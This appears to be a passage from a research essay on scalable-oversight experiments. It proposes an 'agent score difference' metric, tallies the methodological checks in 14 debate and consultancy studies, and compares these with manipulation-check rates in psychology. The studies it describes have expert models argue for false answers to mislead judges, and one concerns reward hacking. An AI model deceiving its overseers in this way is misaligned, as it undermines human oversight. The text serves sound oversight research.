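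Their alternative, the agent score difference, measures how much an expert gains by being honest. The experimenter runs each question twice, with the expert arguing for the true answer in one run and the false answer in the other:

agent score difference = log *p*(true) − log *p*(false).

Here *p*(true) is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after the expert argues for it, and *p*(false) is the probability that the judge gives the false answer after the expert argues for that. If the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logs is about 0.29. If the judge believes honest and dishonest experts equally, the difference is zero.

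Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried this on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and stronger models as the experts, some of which had a calculator. For the results they used a variant of the formula without logarithms, which works out at twice the gap between the two probabilities:

| Condition | Agent score difference | Gap between the two probabilities |
|---|---|---|
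| Judge alone | 1.24 | 62 points |
| One argument, no questions from the judge | 1.23 | 61 points |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 | 14 to 18 points |
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 | 68 to 71 points |

The gap was at least 50 points wider with debate than with consultancy, but only 7 to 9 points wider than with the judge alone. Consultancy also did far worse than a single argument, so questioning the expert seems to have made this judge easier to mislead.

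The experiment was small and used only one judge, so the difference between the baselines matters more than the exact figures. The measure also depends on models arguing convincingly for false answers when told to, so the experimenter still has to check how well they argue.

Researchers disagree on what should replace ordinary consultancy. Elasky and colleagues prefer open consultancy because it doesn't handicap the expert by making it defend an answer it would not otherwise give. Michael objected that their critic was also free to agree, so the experiment no longer tested debate between adversaries, which he considers essential for scalable oversight. Open consultancy is the better baseline for testing whether debate improves on a model that is trying to answer correctly. Assigned wrong answers are more useful for testing whether debate protects against one that is trying to deceive. An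 experiment that includes both, along with a judge working alone, can show whether debate adds anything or only undoes the harm of one-sided persuasion.

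## How often published studies report these checks

Readers can weigh a null result this way only if the researchers report their checks. A brief search found no survey of how often oversight experiments include such reports, so the table below is a new, informal count of 14 studies from 2022 to 2026. Each study has a judge and an expert who is meant to be stronger or better informed, and compares the judge's accuracy, or the rewards based on the judge's verdicts, across protocols or with an unaided judge.

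The entries mean the following:

- **Measured:** the researchers measured it in their own study.
- **Borrowed:** they took the figure from other work.
- **Judge only:** they tested the judge alone, but the count found no such test of the expert.
- **Partial:** they measured something close to the check.
- **Not found:** neither the main text nor the appendices describe the check.
- **A dash:** the count leaves the question open, because an appendix may describe the check.

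| Study | Judges | Result | Expert and judge each tested alone | Ceiling | Expert's performance | Oracle control | Judge's understanding of the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, single-turn, 2022 | Human | Null | Judge only | Not found | Measured | Partial | Not found |
| Parrish and colleagues, two-turn, 2022 | Human | Null | Borrowed, judge only | Not found | Measured | Not found | Partial |
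| Bowman and colleagues, 2022 | Human | Positive | Measured | Borrowed | – | – | – |
| Michael and colleagues, 2023 | Human | Mixed | Judge only | Measured | Measured | – | – |
| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | Both | Positive | Measured | Measured for models, borrowed for humans | Measured | – | – |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | Model | Mixed | Measured | Measured on some tasks | – | – | – |
| Arnesen and colleagues, 2024 | Model | Positive | – | – | Measured | – | Partial |
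| Rahman and colleagues, 2025 | Both | Positive | Judge only | – | – | – | – |
| Recchia and colleagues, 2025 | Human | Null | Measured | – | Measured | – | Measured |
| Elasky and Nakasako, February 2026 | Model | Null | Judge only | – | – | – | – |
| Elasky and colleagues, May 2026 | Model | Mixed | Measured | – | Measured | – | – |
| Jiang and colleagues, 2026 | Model | Positive | Judge only | – | – | – | – |
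| Carro and colleagues, 2026 | Both | Mixed | Judge measured, expert borrowed | – | – | – | – |
| *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, 2026 | Model | Positive | – | Measured | Measured | Measured | – |

The totals are minimums, because some of the dashes probably hide checks:

| Check | Measured | Partial or borrowed | Not found | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert and judge each tested alone | 5 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
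| Ceiling | 4 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Expert's performance | 8 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Oracle control | 1 | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Judge's understanding of the rules | 1 | 2 | 1 | 10 |

### Common checks and rare ones

At least 11 of the 14 studies measured how well judges did without help, but only five clearly tested the expert too. Carro and colleagues call it essential to account for judges' prior beliefs, yet they relied partly on published leaderboards to show that their debater was more capable than the judges.

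Researchers may feel that they don't need to test human experts. In the single-turn study, Parrish and colleagues didn't tell their writers which of the two answers was correct. The writers had the whole story, so they could probably tell in most cases, but the paper doesn't report asking them. Having each writer pick an answer before learning which side to argue would have taken seconds and measured how often they were right.

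Ceilings are less common than floors, and two studies of very similar questions show how much the source of a ceiling matters. Khan and colleagues used the 89% that the dataset's creators had reported for readers without a time limit, and didn't test human judges who had read the story. Their human judges scored 60% without help and 88% after a debate, so debate closed 97% of the gap to that ceiling. But Khan and colleagues had kept only questions that every untimed reader had answered correctly, and they expected the true ceiling to be higher than 89%. If it was 100%, debate closed 70% of the gap.

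Michael and colleagues made their own estimate of the ceiling from forms that debaters filled in after each session. Debaters rated whether the official answer was actually correct, from 1 (wrong) to 5 (right). They gave a 3 in 10% of cases, a 2 in 1% and a 1 in 2%. The researchers counted each 3 as half a correct answer, which gave a ceiling of about 92.5%. With that ceiling, Khan and colleagues' debates closed 86% of the gap.

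Almost any study with human experts could copy this method, because it adds only one item to a form. However, the debaters had already seen the official answer when they rated it, which may have made them more willing to accept it. The researchers also note that the true ceiling could be above 92.5%, because a reader can sometimes guess the intended answer while believing that it's wrong.

Eight studies measured how well the experts performed, which makes this the most common of the five checks, but the quality of the measurements varied widely. Khan and colleagues ran a tournament between debaters, while the single-turn study is marked "measured" mainly because of a hiring test. In the test, 24 candidates each wrote ten arguments about one passage. Two of the researchers scored the arguments for how convincing they were, how useful the quotations were and how closely a judge would have to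 read them, and the top 14 candidates got the job. This is decent evidence that the writers could argue well when they started, but weaker evidence about the quality of the 2,944 arguments in the released dataset.

In the table, only the training experiment that rewarded a model for correct answers clearly has an oracle control. The same condition also served as its ceiling. Giving a judge the full text counts here only as a ceiling, because the judge still has to find the decisive passage. The snippets in the single-turn study count as a partial oracle control.

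Tests of whether judges understand the rules are just as rare. Recchia and colleagues asked comprehension questions during the instructions. Other researchers took trouble over their judges but tested something else:

- Parrish and colleagues gave 400 people a reading test for the single-turn study and admitted the 249 who scored above 90%.
- Khan and colleagues trained 30 judges and kept 21, based on how often they agreed with each other and how well they explained their verdicts.
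- Michael and colleagues explained to every judge how the questions had been written, and held regular sessions to discuss what had gone wrong.

Each of these steps probably improved the judging, but none would reliably catch a judge who reads well and still misunderstands what the experts are trying to do.

In early rounds of the two-turn study, for example, judges were more confident than Parrish and colleagues had expected. The researchers surveyed the judges, and 28 replied. Several avoided abstaining because they didn't want to seem indecisive, or because they thought the goal was to pick whichever answer sounded more correct. The researchers then changed the payments to favour abstaining, told judges that deciding when to abstain was a key part of the task, and promised not to disqualify anyone for abstaining often. Abstentions rose from 7–8% of judgments to 20–26%.

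The payments and the explanation changed at the same time, so the rise doesn't show how much of the problem came from misunderstanding. The survey replies suggest that at least some of it did. The table lists this check as partial because it covered only the rules on abstaining.

### Comparing types of study

Five of the studies used only human judges, six used only model judges and three used both. Four of the five human-only studies and three of the six model-only studies report checks on the expert's performance. That difference is far too small to interpret with so few studies.

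The difference in ceilings has a more obvious explanation, which is the cost of human readers. Measuring a ceiling for a model judge takes only a second run, while measuring one for people means paying new readers to spend perhaps half an hour on each story. Michael and colleagues' study is the only one in the table that clearly measured a ceiling for human judges, and even they estimated it from ratings instead of having new readers answer the questions. Borrowing a ceiling is an understandable way to save money, but testing new readers on a sample of 50 or 100 questions would often be affordable.

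Four studies had null results, six had positive ones and four had mixed ones. Three of the four null studies measured the expert's performance, compared with three of the six positive ones. Researchers who find no benefit have more reason to check whether their experts performed well, so a real difference would not be surprising. But if one more null study had lacked the check, the two rates would be equal.

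The missing ceilings matter more. None of the four null studies has a ceiling in the count, although two of those entries are unresolved. Other evidence partly makes up for this in two of the studies. Snippets raised accuracy in the single-turn study, and two people working without AI help scored around 90% in Recchia and colleagues' second study, so judges in both studies had room to improve.

### How far to trust the count

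The sample is small and far from random. The studies are well known or useful for explaining how checks work, which probably makes checks look more common than they are. They are also not independent of each other. Samuel Bowman is an author of five of the 14, and all five used questions from QuALITY, whose creators had published a figure that later researchers could borrow as a ceiling. Five studies in the sample had a measured or borrowed ceiling, and Bowman is an author of three of them.

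A different selection of studies could easily change the totals for the rarest checks. Two experiments outside the table have something close to an oracle control. The mid-2026 training comparison on competition mathematics also used a reward for correct answers, and in the image experiment a program picked the most helpful squares for the judge. Adding both would raise the total for oracle controls from one to three.

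The open entries also add uncertainty, since between 4 and 11 of the studies measured a ceiling, depending on what the appendices contain. Nobody has coded the table a second time, and another coder could reasonably decide several entries differently, for example by rejecting a hiring test as a measure of performance or by counting the snippets as a full oracle control.

Researchers may also have run a check without reporting it. They often test their prompts, questions and judges informally before an experiment and mention this only briefly or not at all. Michael and colleagues describe their pilot experiments in an appendix, but a shorter paper might have left them out. A check marked "not found" may therefore have been run, but readers can't use it. Researchers could settle most of these questions by including a short table of the checks they ran, the results, and the checks they skipped.

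### What social psychologists report

Social psychologists have counted checks more systematically. Many of their experiments try to put people into a particular state of mind, for example by giving them insulting feedback to make them angry. An experiment with no evidence that the insult caused anger relies on face validity, meaning only that the method looks as though it should work.

Chester and Lasko (2021), in *Construct Validation of Experimental Manipulations in Social Psychology*, followed a preregistered plan to code 348 manipulations from the 2017 issues of the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. Roughly two fifths relied on face validity alone (about 42%, according to *An untested foundation?*, an announcement in VCU News from the researchers' university). Most of the manipulations were created for the study that used them and had not been validated beforehand. When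 researchers included a manipulation check, it was usually a single question asking participants how they felt.

Chester told the university that there isn't enough evidence to know whether the untested manipulations worked. Similarly, a null result from an oversight experiment with no checks may be sound, but readers don't have the evidence to know.

A later paper, *What do we manipulate when reminding people of (not) having control?*, reports that about a third of the 348 manipulations came with a manipulation check. That figure may be inaccurate, because the paper also reports that 48% relied on face validity, which doesn't match the original paper.

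Fiedler et al. examined the 2018 issues of the same journal's section on attitudes and social cognition. They chose it because Hauser and colleagues had found more manipulation checks there than in the other journals they reviewed, so its use of checks should be close to the best in psychology. Of the section's 143 experiments, 71 (50%) had a check of some kind, but only nine (6%) had one that Fiedler et al. considered genuine.

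The drop from 50% to 6% depends heavily on the definition of "genuine". Some checks tested only whether participants remembered the instructions, and others gave away what the researchers hoped to find. But the published breakdown also includes a middle group, about 19% of all the studies, that tested whether the manipulation had its intended effect but didn't try to rule out unintended ones. The nine seem to be the experiments that tried to do both. Counting the middle group too raises the share with a useful check to about three in ten.

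The breakdown also suggests that many experiments had no check because the researchers may not have considered one. In nearly half of the 143 experiments, the article never mentioned checks, and no article reported that the researchers had considered a check and decided against it.

### Why the rates aren't comparable

Every study in the oversight table has at least one of the five checks, at least partly, while two fifths of the psychological manipulations had no supporting evidence. This difference is weak evidence that oversight researchers are more careful, because most of the oversight studies get their entry in the first column from a judge working without help. That is an ordinary comparison condition, which many researchers would include without thinking of it as a check.

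The column on the expert's performance is probably the closest equivalent of a psychological manipulation check, since the experts' arguments are what the experimenter adds. Eight studies have that check and it is unclear whether the other six do, so the share without it could be from zero to 43%, a range that includes Chester and Lasko's figure.

The three counts also use different units. Chester and Lasko counted manipulations, of which one article can contain many, and they accepted a pilot test as evidence. Fiedler et al. counted experiments. The oversight table counts whole studies, so a study that measured a ceiling on three of its nine tasks counts the same as one that measured it on all of them. Both psychology reviews included every eligible study from a set of journal issues. Fiedler et al. had at least two people code each article, and the coders agreed 87% of the time on whether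 an experiment had a check. The oversight count neither selected studies this way nor had a second coder.

Checks are often easier to run in oversight experiments than in psychology, because researchers can search a transcript instead of questioning participants. Oversight researchers therefore have less excuse for leaving checks out, and reporting them as often as psychologists do would not be much of an achievement.

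Fiedler et al. say that once researchers have shown that a treatment works, later experiments with the same procedure can rely on that result and repeat the check only occasionally. Oversight researchers can likewise reuse a measured ceiling if the questions and conditions stay the same. They can rely less on earlier checks of experts and judges, because each new model may argue differently, refuse different assignments or accept a consultant's claims more readily than the last one did.
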